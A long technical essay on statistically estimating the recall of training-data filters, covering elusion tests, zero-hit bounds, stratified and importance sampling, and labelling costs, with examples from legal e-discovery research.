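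Legal teams often make a version of this mistake. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes reviewers who sample the unread documents and stop if none are relevant. If some are, they add the sample to the software's training data, resume the review, and test again later. Because the review stops only when a sample contains no relevant documents, it is more likely to end on a lucky sample than an unlucky one. A filter developer who audits, adjusts and audits again has the same problem. A filter exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

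### An interval for recall

The calculations so far treat the number of detected targets, 98,000, as known. In practice the developer has to estimate this number too, by labelling a sample of the flagged documents. If 10 of 1,000 flagged documents are targets, the 95% interval for precision runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, so the flagged set of 10 million could contain between 48,000 and 183,000 targets.

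Recall therefore depends on two uncertain numbers. A simple method splits the 5% risk of error equally between them, then combines the lowest plausible number of detected targets with the highest plausible number of misses. The zero-hit bound becomes 3.7/n instead of 3/n, which gives 365,000 misses for 10,000 clean labels. With 48,000 detected targets, the lower limit on recall drops from 25% to 12%. Labelling 10,000 flagged documents instead of 1,000 would raise this limit to about 18%. More flagged labels can't raise it much further, because most of the uncertainty is about the kept set.

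This method is safe but makes the interval wider than necessary. Webber compared nine ways of calculating a two-sided 95% interval for recall, using simulated searches whose true recall was known. One group of simulations imitated legal searches, with large collections and fairly rare targets. Another used small collections in which the auditor labels a large share of the documents. A 95% interval should contain the true recall in 95% of cases. The table shows six of the nine methods.

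| Method | Legal searches | Small collections |
|---|---|---|
| Treat recall as a simple proportion | 70% | 93% |
| Normal approximation | 86% | 93% |
| Normal approximation, with one hit and one non-hit added to each sample | 90% | 95% |
| Koopman's interval for a ratio of two proportions | 95% | 97% |
| Beta distributions | 95% | 92% |
| Beta-binomial distributions | 95% | 95% |

The normal approximation, which organisers of legal search competitions had used, is least reliable in the cases that matter most for a filter audit. If the sample of kept documents contains no targets, the approximation gives a recall of 100% with a margin of error of zero.

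Webber recommends the beta-binomial method. It starts with a weak assumption about each set, roughly equivalent to having already seen half a target document and half a harmless one, and updates it with the labels. It then draws a plausible number of targets for the flagged set and another for the kept set, and calculates the resulting recall. It repeats this 40,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The calculation takes about a twentieth of a second.

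An auditor of a web-scale filter should be careful with this method when the sample contains no hits, because the result then depends heavily on the method's starting assumption. For a sample of n documents with no hits, its one-sided bound is about 1.9/n, compared with 3/n for the exact method. In the example, that is 190,000 missed documents instead of 297,000. If the true number were slightly above 190,000, about 15% of samples would still contain no hits. Webber wanted intervals that are right 95% of the time on average across many searches, which makes sense for comparing search systems. The lowest prevalence in the legal simulations was 0.3%, thirty times that of the example corpus. A developer who wants a guarantee about one particular filter should use the exact bound.

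Any of these intervals is better than a bare projection, which, as Webber warns, gives auditors an incentive to use small samples. For the example filter, an auditor who projects from 10,000 labeled kept documents has a 98% chance of reporting perfect recall, compared with 13% for an auditor who labels a million.

### Sampling the whole corpus instead

Lawyers also have a method that avoids the ratio. The auditor draws random documents from the whole collection, both flagged and kept, and labels them until the sample contains about 400 targets. The proportion of these targets that the filter had flagged is the estimate of recall. If it flagged 300 of 400, the estimate is 75%, with an exact interval from 70.5% to 79.2%. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, calls this the direct method and estimates that it requires about 400/π labels, where π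 is the prevalence. That is 40,000 labels at a prevalence of 1%, and 4 million for the example corpus.

Some lawyers hoped to save money by estimating the numerator and denominator of recall separately, from 385 random documents each. Dimm cites a simulation by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, two specialists in legal search, in which 770 documents at 1% prevalence gave estimates off by 25 points or more. Errors that large are unsurprising because 770 such documents would contain about eight targets. Dimm also proved that one of these ratio methods needs at least as many labels as the direct method to get within five points.

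An auditor can't easily avoid reviewing a large sample, because missed documents are about as rare in the kept set as in the whole corpus. In the example, four million random documents from either one contain about eight missed ones. Sampling the flagged set separately makes counting the detected targets much less work, but it doesn't make the missed ones easier to find. To review fewer documents, the auditor needs some way of guessing where the misses are, such as the filter's own scores.

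A developer who only needs to know whether recall is high enough can sometimes stop earlier. Dimm designed a test with up to five stages, at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 targets. In the version with a dividing line at 90% recall, the filter passes at the first stage if it flagged all 25 targets and fails if it flagged 20 or fewer. If it flagged 21 to 24, the test continues to the next stage. Dimm set the limits so that the whole test has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a filter with recall below 85%, and at most a 2.5% chance of failing one with recall above 95%.

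The example filter would pass the first stage 60% of the time, after about 250,000 labels. Both figures are close to those of the zero-hit test for 90% recall, but a filter that misses one of the 25 targets gets a larger sample instead of failing. However, passing now guarantees only 85% recall.

### Setting the threshold from the sample

Lewis and colleagues turn the problem around. Instead of asking what recall a review has reached, their rule tells the reviewers how far to go. They first draw a random sample that contains r relevant documents. The main review then proceeds without reference to the sample, and stops when it has found the j-th of those r documents. For a recall goal t, j is the smallest number for which

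Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) tᵏ(1 − t)^(r−k) ≥ 0.95.

Here C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of r. The sum is the chance that fewer than j of the sampled documents are in the first t of all relevant ones. When that chance is at least 95%, a review that has found j of the sampled documents has very probably reached its goal. Fixing r and j in advance avoids the bias that repeated testing would cause.

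For 80% recall, the rule requires the review to have found 14 out of 14 sampled relevant documents, 28 out of 30, 135 out of 158, or 380 out of 457. In the first case, if the review had found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it had found all 14 in the sample would be below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%.

A filter's scores also rank documents, so a developer could use this rule to set a threshold. The developer would collect r random targets that played no part in training, then lower the threshold until the filter flags j of them. To reach 98% recall with the smallest possible sample, the filter has to flag all 149 targets in it, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. At one target in 10,000 documents, finding 149 takes about 1.5 million labels, the same number as the elusion test needs for 98% recall. But this procedure always ends with a usable threshold, as long as the classifier ranks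 the targets above most harmless text.

It is often worth sampling more documents than the minimum. If the filter has to flag every sampled target, a single unusual page with a score near zero can lower the threshold so far that the filter removes most of the corpus. Lewis and colleagues saw the same effect in simulated reviews of a standard text collection. In one category, the worst of 100 runs with 14 sampled documents required 14 times as much reviewing as the worst with 30. For a filter, the equivalent of that extra reviewing is harmless text discarded unnecessarily.

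### How elusion tests have gone wrong

All these bounds assume that the labels are right and that the auditor samples every place where a target could be lost. Legal reviews have often met neither condition.

O'Halloran and colleagues studied a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for material on ten topics, using a leading commercial tool and a rival tool. For six topics, the researchers compared two estimates of the commercial tool's recall. The first came from the elusion test that its vendor recommends, and the second came from samples of every group of documents, including those the barristers had already marked relevant or irrelevant. An independent reviewer labelled these samples without knowing the earlier decisions. Harbison and colleagues, an overlapping team, reported on the same project but gave somewhat different figures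 for the second estimate.

| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewers | Blind samples, O'Halloran and colleagues | Blind samples, Harbison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

According to O'Halloran and colleagues' figures, the original reviewers' elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 points on five topics and understated it on one. They conclude that lawyers should abandon the test. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that conclusion suggests, because two members of the team, Grossman and Cormack, created the rival tool, which did better on every comparison, and because the 20-point gap on topic 3 shrinks to one point with Harbison and colleagues' figures. But large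 gaps remain on topics 1, 7 and 9 with either set of figures.

Part of the explanation is that the reviewers wanted to find few relevant documents. They knew that the software had rejected the sampled documents and that finding relevant ones would mean more work. Harbison and colleagues suspect that the reviewers therefore applied a stricter standard than in the main review. Topic 6 had an ambiguous definition, so reviewers could justify calling almost anything irrelevant, and its two elusion tests gave recall estimates of 98% and 100%. Using new reviewers did not solve the problem. They raised the recall estimate from 67% to 93% on topic 7 and lowered it from 91% to 40% on topic 9.

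An elusion test of unread documents treats every earlier human decision as correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026), an article from a professional association for legal document specialists, gives a hypothetical case with 5 million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so the elusion test gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, as are 300,000 of those marked irrelevant. Recall is therefore actually 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

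Something similar happened in a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which Cameron describes in *Gen AI TAR*. Redgrave reviewed the same 45,004 documents from an opioid lawsuit twice, once with generative AI and once with older ranking software and 24 human reviewers. According to ACEDS, an elusion sample for the older software contained no relevant documents, which gave a recall of 100%. An expert who labelled a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing what the software or reviewers had decided, put recall at 64%. The reviewers had rejected many relevant documents that the software had correctly shown them, and the elusion sample couldn't include those because it was drawn only from unread documents. ACEDS also reports that courts in two large American cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, had already refused to accept elusion samples alone.

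A data filter with one automatic stage has no such middle group, because every document is either flagged or kept. A filter has one if a second stage restores flagged documents, as in the filter of O'Brien and colleagues. An auditor who samples only the documents that passed the keyword list would never see a target that the second stage had restored, so the sample has to come from the documents kept after every stage has run.

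The Redgrave results also show how little one can learn from an elusion rate alone. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the AI review had a recall of 88% and an elusion rate of 1%, while the human-assisted review had a recall of 64% and an elusion rate of 3%. Both elusion rates sound low, but the human-assisted review missed three times as many relevant documents.

Biased labels are harder to rule out. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels are independent of the process being evaluated. For a filter audit, the obvious precaution is to mix flagged documents with kept ones and hide which is which, so that labellers apply the same standard to both. This precaution matters most in zero-hit tests because, as Dimm points out, a labeller can turn a failure into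 a pass by calling one borderline document harmless.

### Bounding tokens instead of documents

A bound on the number of missed documents doesn't bound the number of tokens in them. The 297,000 documents that could remain after a clean sample of 10,000 would contain about 250 million tokens if they were web pages of average length, and 2.9 billion if they were academic papers. A sample of documents can't show which figure is closer, because it is mostly web pages, and even if the filter missed some long documents, the sample could easily include none of them.

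Financial auditors have a similar problem, since one false invoice for a million dollars matters more than a hundred false invoices for ten dollars each. They solve it by sampling dollars instead of invoices. They give every dollar in the accounts the same chance of selection, then check the invoice that each selected dollar belongs to. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore a hundred times as likely to be selected as one for $100.

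To sample a corpus by token, the auditor lists the kept documents with a running total of their tokens, picks n random positions between one and the total, and labels the document at each position. A document with 9,600 tokens is twelve times as likely to be picked as one with 800. If the same document is picked twice, the auditor labels it once and counts it twice. Every token has an equal chance of selection, so the share of draws that land on a target document estimates the share of kept tokens in missed documents, and the earlier bounds still apply. If none of the n draws lands on a target document, the upper bound on the share of kept tokens in missed documents is 3/n.

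At 840 tokens per document, the example's kept set contains about 832 billion tokens. If 10,000 draws weighted by document length turned up no targets, the upper bound on tokens in missed documents would be about 250 million, with no assumption about how long those documents are. That is still far more than the 1.7 million tokens that 2,000 missed web pages would contain. Weighting by length makes the bound apply to tokens, but it doesn't make rare targets easier to find.

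The labeller can judge just the passage around the selected token instead of the whole document, which helps when the document is a book. These judgements give an estimate of the share of text in target passages, including those in otherwise harmless books.

The auditor can draw the tokens from the final training mix instead of the stored corpus. The bound then applies to the text the model will train on. If the developer repeats a source four times, each of its tokens is four times as likely to be drawn.

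## How much does stratified sampling help?

Nearly all the documents in a random sample of the kept set were unlikely to be targets, so labelling them finds few misses. If the filter is a classifier, it has already scored every document, and most of the misses should be just below the threshold. In stratified sampling, the auditor splits the kept set into bands of similar score, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each, usually labelling a larger share of the high-scoring bands.

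The auditor can't simply count the hits, because a target in a heavily sampled band is more likely to turn up than one in a thinly sampled band. Each hit has to stand for the unlabelled documents in its own band. If the auditor labels one document in 100, each target found there counts as 100. For a band h with K_h documents, n_h labels and k_h targets among those labels,

estimated misses = Σ K_h k_h / n_h.

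This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each hit by one divided by its band's sampling fraction, n_h / K_h. A missed document in band h enters the sample with probability n_h / K_h and adds K_h / n_h to the total when it does, so on average it adds exactly one. The average estimate over many audits therefore equals the true number of misses.

Stratified sampling doesn't require good classifier scores. As Wei and colleagues point out, a human still decides what each sampled document is, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it. Leaving out a score band does bias the estimate, because targets in that band can't be sampled, and each adds zero to the expected count instead of one. An auditor who skips the lowest-scoring documents because they are "obviously harmless" is assuming what the audit was meant to test.

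### Three bands of 10,000 labels

Suppose the 2,000 misses in the running example are spread over three score bands, and the auditor labels 10,000 documents in each.

| Band | Documents | Misses | Expected hits | Weight of one hit | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 1 million | 1,200 | 12 | 100 | 350 |
| Middle | 49 million | 600 | 0.12 | 4,900 | 1,700 |
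| Bottom | 940 million | 200 | 0.002 | 94,000 | 4,300 |

The method works well near the threshold. The auditor finds about 12 targets and estimates 1,200 misses, give or take 350. If the auditor instead spread the same 30,000 labels at random over the kept set, they would have a 94% chance of finding no targets.

The other two bands, however, yield no hits in 88% of audits, so the auditor estimates about 1,200 misses in total when there are 2,000. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a few audits find a target in the middle band, which adds 4,900 to the estimate, or in the bottom band, which adds 94,000. The true standard error of the estimated total is about 4,700, but an auditor who calculated it from the sample would usually get 350, because a band with no hits appears to have no variance.

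Webber found a similar gap when recalculating results from a 2009 legal search competition. The organisers had used stratified sampling and had sampled only sparsely from the documents that no team had retrieved. For one team, the normal approximation gave a recall range of 83% to 90%, while Webber's method gave 62% to 88%.

### Where the labels should go

If p_h is the share of band h that consists of targets, and the auditor labels only a small part of each band, the variance of the estimate is approximately

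Σ K_h² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises this for a fixed total of n labels:

n_h = n × K_h √(p_h (1 − p_h)) / Σ K_j √(p_j (1 − p_j)).

Optimal allocation gives a band more labels if it is large or if its documents are a mixture of targets and non-targets. The sampling fraction in band h is proportional to √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the miss rate, the share of the band's documents that are targets. When targets are rare, this is close to √p_h, so a band with a hundred times the miss rate of another needs only ten times the sampling fraction.

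In the example, Neyman allocation puts about 1,600 labels near the threshold, 8,000 in the middle band and 20,300 in the bottom band. The bottom band gets two-thirds of the labels, even though labeling there will almost certainly turn up nothing, because a single missed target document in that band would change the estimated total so much. The standard error falls to 3,700, compared with 4,700 for equal allocation and 8,100 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need nearly five times as many labels to match the standard error of Neyman allocation.

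That is a large saving, but a standard error of 3,700 is not much use when the true number is 2,000. Getting it down to 400 would take 2.6 million labels with Neyman allocation and 12.4 million with random sampling.

The saving comes entirely from sampling the bands at different rates. If the auditor labels documents from each band in proportion to the band's size, stratification reduces the variance by less than 0.1% in the example. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, similarly found that stratified sampling with proportional allocation did little better than random sampling for evaluating software that matches records between databases. But *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) proves that the variance under proportional allocation can't exceed that of a random sample drawn with replacement.

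Stratified sampling can do worse than random sampling if the bands are sampled at unequal rates. If the scores in the example were useless, so that the 2,000 misses were spread evenly over the kept set, 10,000 labels per band would give a standard error of 13,400, compared with 8,100 from random sampling.

Neyman allocation also requires the miss rates, which the auditor is trying to estimate. The usual solution is to label a small pilot sample in each band, estimate the rates from it, and allocate the remaining labels accordingly. Wei and colleagues tested this on the comments that their ten-keyword filter had let through, 4.1% of which were toxic. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands of equal score width, and using too many bands wasted labels on the pilot.

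They then tried stratification on six Reddit forums, using a classifier trained on personal attacks from a seventh. Between 1.5% and 7% of visible comments were attacks. Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, which is useful given that the classifier wasn't trained on these forums.

A pilot is much less informative when targets are rare. To avoid giving any band zero labels, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary target and one imaginary non-target to each pilot sample. With a pilot of 1,000 labels per band in the running example, the samples from the middle and bottom bands would almost always contain no real targets, so the imaginary target would determine those bands' estimated rates. The formula would then give the bottom band about 95% of the labels, close to its share of the documents, and most of the benefit of stratification would disappear.

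### The smallest sampling fraction

Stratification hurts when a developer needs an upper bound to rule out a large number of misses. With no hits in 10,000 labels from the bottom band, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 targets per 10,000 documents, or 282,000 misses in that band. If the auditor had spread all 30,000 labels at random across the kept set and found nothing, the bound for the whole set would be 99,000. The stratified audit therefore guarantees only 26% recall, compared with 50% for the random one.

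The reason is simple to derive. Write s_h for the sampling fraction n_h / K_h, and suppose band h contains M_h misses. The chance that the sample contains none of them is about

exp(−Σ s_h M_h).

The audit can't exclude a set of misses at 95% confidence unless this chance is below 5%, which requires Σ s_h M_h to be more than 3. The worst case that remains has as many misses as possible while keeping the sum at 3. Each miss adds its band's sampling fraction to the sum, so the worst case puts every miss in the band with the smallest fraction. Therefore

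upper bound ≈ 3 / (smallest sampling fraction).

The bottom band's fraction is 1 in 94,000, and three times 94,000 is 282,000. Labelling more documents near the threshold wouldn't change this figure.

The smallest fraction can't exceed the average, n / K, where K is the size of the kept set. So the bound can't be lower than 3K / n, the bound from a random sample. A stratified sample reaches that limit only if it draws from every band at the same rate. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) proves a related result for checking vote counts: if auditors sample precincts from each county in proportion to its size, they can safely analyse the sampled precincts as one random sample.

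The same unequal sampling fractions that make the estimate more precise also weaken the bound.

Finding some targets near the threshold raises the bound slightly, because the auditor has to allow for those misses too. A simple method is to calculate a separate bound for each band and add them up. With 12 hits near the threshold, none elsewhere, and the 5% risk split equally among the bands, this gives a bound of 407,000 missed targets. The method is valid but conservative, since it assumes that all three samples happened to contain unusually few targets.

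*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum for confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid even if the auditor checks the results after every label. These would solve the repeated-testing problem but not the bottom-band problem. The paper's formula for dividing labels among strata assumes that the intervals for all strata shrink at similar rates, and the paper recommends separate treatment for strata where nearly all labels are the same.

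Oversampling only the band where misses are common is a sensible compromise. The auditor could put 3,000 of the 30,000 labels near the threshold and spread the other 27,000 at random over the rest of the kept set. They would probably find three or four targets near the threshold and estimate about 1,200 misses there, with a standard error of around 630. The bound for the rest would be 110,000, not much above 99,000.

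The developer may not need that estimate for long, however. Lowering the threshold to remove the whole near-threshold band would catch its 1,200 misses and raise recall from 98% to 99.2%, but would discard another million documents on top of the 10 million already flagged. This would catch most of the misses that stratified sampling measures well and leave the 800 that it measures badly.

### Assumptions that would lower the bound

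In the worst case, 282,000 targets are at the bottom of the ranking, which seems implausible for any decent classifier. An auditor might want to rule this case out by assuming the scores are informative.

The weakest such assumption is that the miss rate never rises as the score falls. In the example, the rate in the bottom band then can't exceed the rate in the middle band, so the 20,000 clean labels from the two bands can be pooled. The bound for those bands falls from 282,000 to about 148,000, which is still more than the random sample gives with no assumption. Even if the near-threshold band had also contained no hits, the bound would be 99,000, the same as for random sampling. The two match because the assumption allows a flat miss rate, and when the rate is flat, a label is equally informative in every band.

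To get a tighter limit, the auditor has to assume how quickly the rate falls. With 12 hits in the band near the threshold, that band contains at most about 1,940 misses at 95% confidence. If the rate then drops at least tenfold from each band to the next, the whole kept set contains at most 30,000 misses, and recall is at least 77%. If it drops at least a hundredfold, the limit is 3,100 misses and recall is at least 97%.

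The choice between assuming a tenfold and a hundredfold drop therefore matters far more than the labels do, and the auditor can't use the labels to settle it. If the rate found near the threshold falls tenfold twice, 10,000 labels in the bottom band have an 11% chance of including a target. If it falls a hundredfold twice, the chance is 0.1%, so the auditor will most likely find no targets in either case. In the example, the rate falls 98-fold and then 58-fold, so the hundredfold assumption is false, although its bound happens to hold.

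The extrapolation may also be wrong because pages of a type that the classifier wasn't trained to recognise can score near zero, however steeply the miss rate falls in the bands above. Suppose the bottom band contained another 10,000 targets, all forum posts that describe a dangerous technique in everyday words. Recall would be 89% instead of 98%, but a sample of 10,000 documents from that band would have a 90% chance of containing none of these posts, and the near-threshold sample would be unchanged.

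Bayesian methods can include such an assumption as a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the auditor believes before labelling. In *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues estimated how many of 45,820 items in an electronic edition of the *Federal Register*, a US government journal, were real documents rather than title pages, indexes or blanks. A random sample of 200 gave a 95% interval about 3,140 documents wide.

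They then wrote a short script that sorted the items into 42,376 apparent documents and 3,444 apparent non-documents. They labelled 185 items from the first group and 15 from the second, and the script had sorted all 200 correctly. This narrowed the interval to a width of 1,244 documents. Including a researcher's prior beliefs about each group narrowed it by about another quarter, to 919. When they labelled another 200 items, they found two that the script had misplaced.

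That was a much easier problem because about 93% of the items were real documents and the corpus was small. In a web-scale audit, the estimate would depend mostly on the prior for the bottom band, as it does above on the factor of ten or a hundred.

A more basic problem is that keyword filters don't score the documents they keep. Every page that passed the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues contains either one listed term or none. An auditor could make a stratum of the pages with one term, but the rest would form a single enormous stratum. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with their ten-keyword filter and solved it by training a separate classifier to score the comments the filter had kept. For a web corpus, this means running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents or more. The classifier can be small and inaccurate without biasing the estimate, but it won't improve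 the assumption-free bound.

### Sampling documents at individual rates

Importance sampling takes stratification further by giving each document its own chance of selection. The auditor draws more often from documents that look likely to be misses, and weights each hit by the inverse of its chance, as before. Marchant and Rubinstein give the selection chances that minimise the estimate's variance in large samples. For recall, their formula makes a kept document's chance proportional to R√p and a flagged document's proportional to (1 − R)√p, where R is the filter's recall and p is the probability that the document is a target. The square root is the same as in Neyman allocation. If recall is 98%, a kept document should be 49 times as likely to be selected as a flagged one with the same p.

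The auditor doesn't know R or p, so Marchant and Rubinstein's method, OASIS, estimates them during labelling. It groups record pairs by score, guesses the share of matches in each group, and updates both the guess and the selection chances after each label. On data with about one match per 3,000 non-matches, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods to estimate the F1 score, not recall alone, with the same accuracy.

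The theoretically optimal chance of drawing a document can be zero if the document seems certain to be harmless, and the estimate may then never converge to the true value. OASIS therefore makes a small share of its draws, one in a thousand in the experiments, at random from the whole pool. This guarantees that the estimate converges, but it provides very few labels for a bound. Out of 30,000 labels on the example's kept set, only about 30 would be random draws. If the method put no other labels in the bottom band, an audit with no hits could not rule out 99 million misses.

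Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, extended the approach to recall, precision-recall curves and other measures. Under their formula, random sampling needs about two million labels to estimate the example filter's 98% recall with a standard error of one percentage point. Their adaptive method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on six of seven datasets after 2,000 labels. Fixed importance sampling did about as well when the classifier's scores were accurate, because the adaptive method then had little left to learn.

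These tests come closest to the conditions of a filter audit, with up to 3,381 non-matches per match. But the pools were small, and some of the classifiers missed most of their targets. In the largest pool, of 676,267 pairs, the classifier's recall was 18.5%, so about one in 4,000 of the pairs it rejected was a miss. In the dataset where misses were rarest, the rate was about one in 30,000, compared with one in 495,000 in the running example.

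Adapting the selection chances also takes labels. In one OASIS run on a pool of 53,753 pairs, they reached their optimum after about 8,500 labels, or 16% of the pool. An audit of 30,000 documents covers 0.003% of the example's kept set, and nearly all of those documents will be non-targets, so their labels will give little information about where the targets are.

Pinterest has used a simpler version every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The system selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. It gives items without a score the day's median, and adds a small constant to every score so that every item has some chance of selection. Compared with selection by views alone,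 this raised the share of violations in the sample six- to elevenfold.

They also tested the method on simulated data in which 0.5% of items were violations. Weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, so the same precision would take about 70% fewer labels. When they made the scores less informative, the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, but the estimate stayed unbiased. Relying on the scores more heavily, by raising them to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few low-scoring violations with very large weights dominated the result.

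This simulation leaves out the hardest case for a filter audit, which is violations that the classifier doesn't recognise at all. Dobi and colleagues drew the violations' scores from a distribution in which the chance of a score below 0.1 is about three in a million, so the roughly 1,500 violations in the simulated population almost certainly included none of this kind.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) studied that kind of failure in *Active Testing*. They wanted to estimate an image classifier's average error from few labels, by selecting the images it was most likely to get wrong. When they used the classifier's own uncertainty to predict which images those were, it underestimated some errors by orders of magnitude, because the classifier was confident and wrong. For one network trained on only 250 images, selecting by the network's own uncertainty was worse than selecting at random.

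Using a second model that made different mistakes did help. A random forest, a much simpler kind of classifier, was the best guide for that network. On larger datasets, Kossen and colleagues used groups of networks as the guide and needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling. For a filter audit, this suggests building the strata from the scores of a different classifier, even a cruder one. The filter's own scores will be least useful for finding its most confident misses.

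| Method | Tested on | How common the targets were | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified with a pilot, Wei and colleagues | news comments kept by a keyword filter | 4.1% | up to half |
| The same | six Reddit forums | 1.5% to 7% | 15% to 42% |
| Weighted by score, Dobi and colleagues | simulated social media posts | 0.5% | about 70%, compared with weighting by views |
| OASIS, Marchant and Rubinstein | matching database records | about 1 in 3,000 | up to 83% |
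| Active testing, Kossen and colleagues | image classification | not a rare-target test | half to three-quarters |

The proportion of labels that stratified sampling saves doesn't shrink as targets get rarer, and in theory it can grow if the scores are good. But the number of labels that random sampling needs grows much faster. In the example, random sampling needs 12.4 million labels for a standard error of 400. Saving 83% of them would still leave 2.1 million to label.

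### Strata from embedding clusters

An auditor can also group documents by content instead of by a score. An embedding model gives documents about similar things similar lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups documents whose lists are close. This could help with the misses that worry auditors most, where a filter overlooks a whole genre, such as forum posts in everyday language. Those posts might be scattered among 940 million other documents in a ranking by score but be close together in a clustering.

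*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) chooses good training data by arranging documents in a tree, with broad clusters that divide into narrower ones. A language model rates a random sample from each cluster. If nearly all of the sample is good, the method keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all of it is bad, the method discards the cluster. Otherwise it repeats the process on the narrower clusters. Models trained on the selected text did better on standard tests than models trained on a random selection.

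The method comes with a guarantee about how much bad text remains, provided that the tree contains clusters that are nearly all good or nearly all bad. The guarantee includes an error term of

√(log(1.3C / δ) / n),

where C is the number of final clusters, n is the number of labels per cluster, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 clusters and a 5% risk, 100,000 labels per cluster bring this term down to 1%. That may be good enough for text quality. Bringing it down to one in 10,000, the prevalence in the running example, would take about a billion labels per cluster. A method that tolerates a few bad documents in a good cluster would also keep most clusters containing rare targets without looking any further.

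Clusters could still serve as strata for an ordinary audit, but the auditor would have to find a cluster that contains misses. Suppose all 200 misses in the bottom band were in a single cluster of 400 documents, among 2.35 million clusters of the same size. Labelling one document from each cluster would take 2.35 million labels and have a 50% chance of finding a target, compared with 39% for a random sample of the same size. Clustering helps more after the first hit, because the auditor can then label the other 399 documents in that cluster and find the rest of the misses.

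## What do labels cost, and what do labelling errors do to the estimate?

Most of the audits described so far need more labels than a developer is likely to pay for. Oard and Webber (2013) collected reading speeds from several reviews in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey of legal search. At the 2006 Legal Track of TREC, a series of search competitions, reviewers read between 12 and 67 documents an hour, depending on the topic. The average was 25 that year and 20 the next, which is three minutes per document. At that speed, the 1.5 million labels needed to show 98% recall in the running example would take 74,000 hours, or 37 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Oard and Webber cite a legal review of about that size, in which 225 attorneys went through 1.6 million documents.

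Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013) estimate in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* that an attorney costs $400 to $800 an hour or more, so each label costs at least $20.

| Labels, with no targets found | Recall they guarantee | Hours | Cost at $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 500 | $200,000 |
| 30,000 | 50% | 1,500 | $600,000 |
| 273,000 | 90% | 13,700 | $5.5 million |
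| 1.5 million | 98% | 74,000 | $30 million |

A biologist may charge less than an American attorney, but even at $50 an hour the last audit would cost $3.7 million.

### Spending labels on the filter instead

A developer also needs labels to train the classifier, and every label used for training is one fewer for the audit. Bagdouri and colleagues studied how to divide labels between the two. In their procedure, the developer first trains the classifier by any method, then chooses the size of a final test sample, draws fresh random documents for it, and uses it once. The developer decides when to stop training without using the test sample, and so can't keep testing until a sample happens to give a good result.

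A better classifier allows a smaller final sample. In the running example, a filter with 98% recall needs 705,000 labels to have a 94% chance of passing a test for 90% recall. A filter with 99.8% recall has about the same chance with 272,000. Using up to 433,000 labels for training would therefore not increase the total number of labels if it raised recall from 98% to 99.8%. It probably won't raise recall that far unless the training labels include the kinds of target that the filter misses.

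Bagdouri and colleagues tested several ways of dividing a budget of 10,000 labels between training and testing a classifier. They used 804,414 Reuters news stories and 29 topics, each covering between 3.1% and 47.4% of the stories, and wanted a 93% chance of passing the final test. In one version, training stopped as soon as the predicted total of training and test labels fell within the budget. Only 79% of the classifiers that reached the final test passed it, because training tended to stop when the classifier looked better than it was. Choosing the best stopping point with hindsight would have saved about 40% of the labels, but the same percentage saving on 1.5 million labels would still leave 900,000.

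### How often experts disagree

Even expensive labels are often wrong, or at least disputed. A common measure of agreement between two labellers is

mutual F1 = 2 × (documents both mark) / (documents A marks + documents B marks).

In the studies that Oard and Webber collected, the mutual F1 between two experts' labels averaged about 0.5 and ranged from 0.33 to 0.76. If two experts mark equally many documents, a mutual F1 of 0.5 means that each marks only half of the other's targets. A filter that reproduced the first expert's labels perfectly would then have 50% recall when measured against the second's. A claim of 98% recall therefore makes sense only if everyone has agreed whose labels define the targets.

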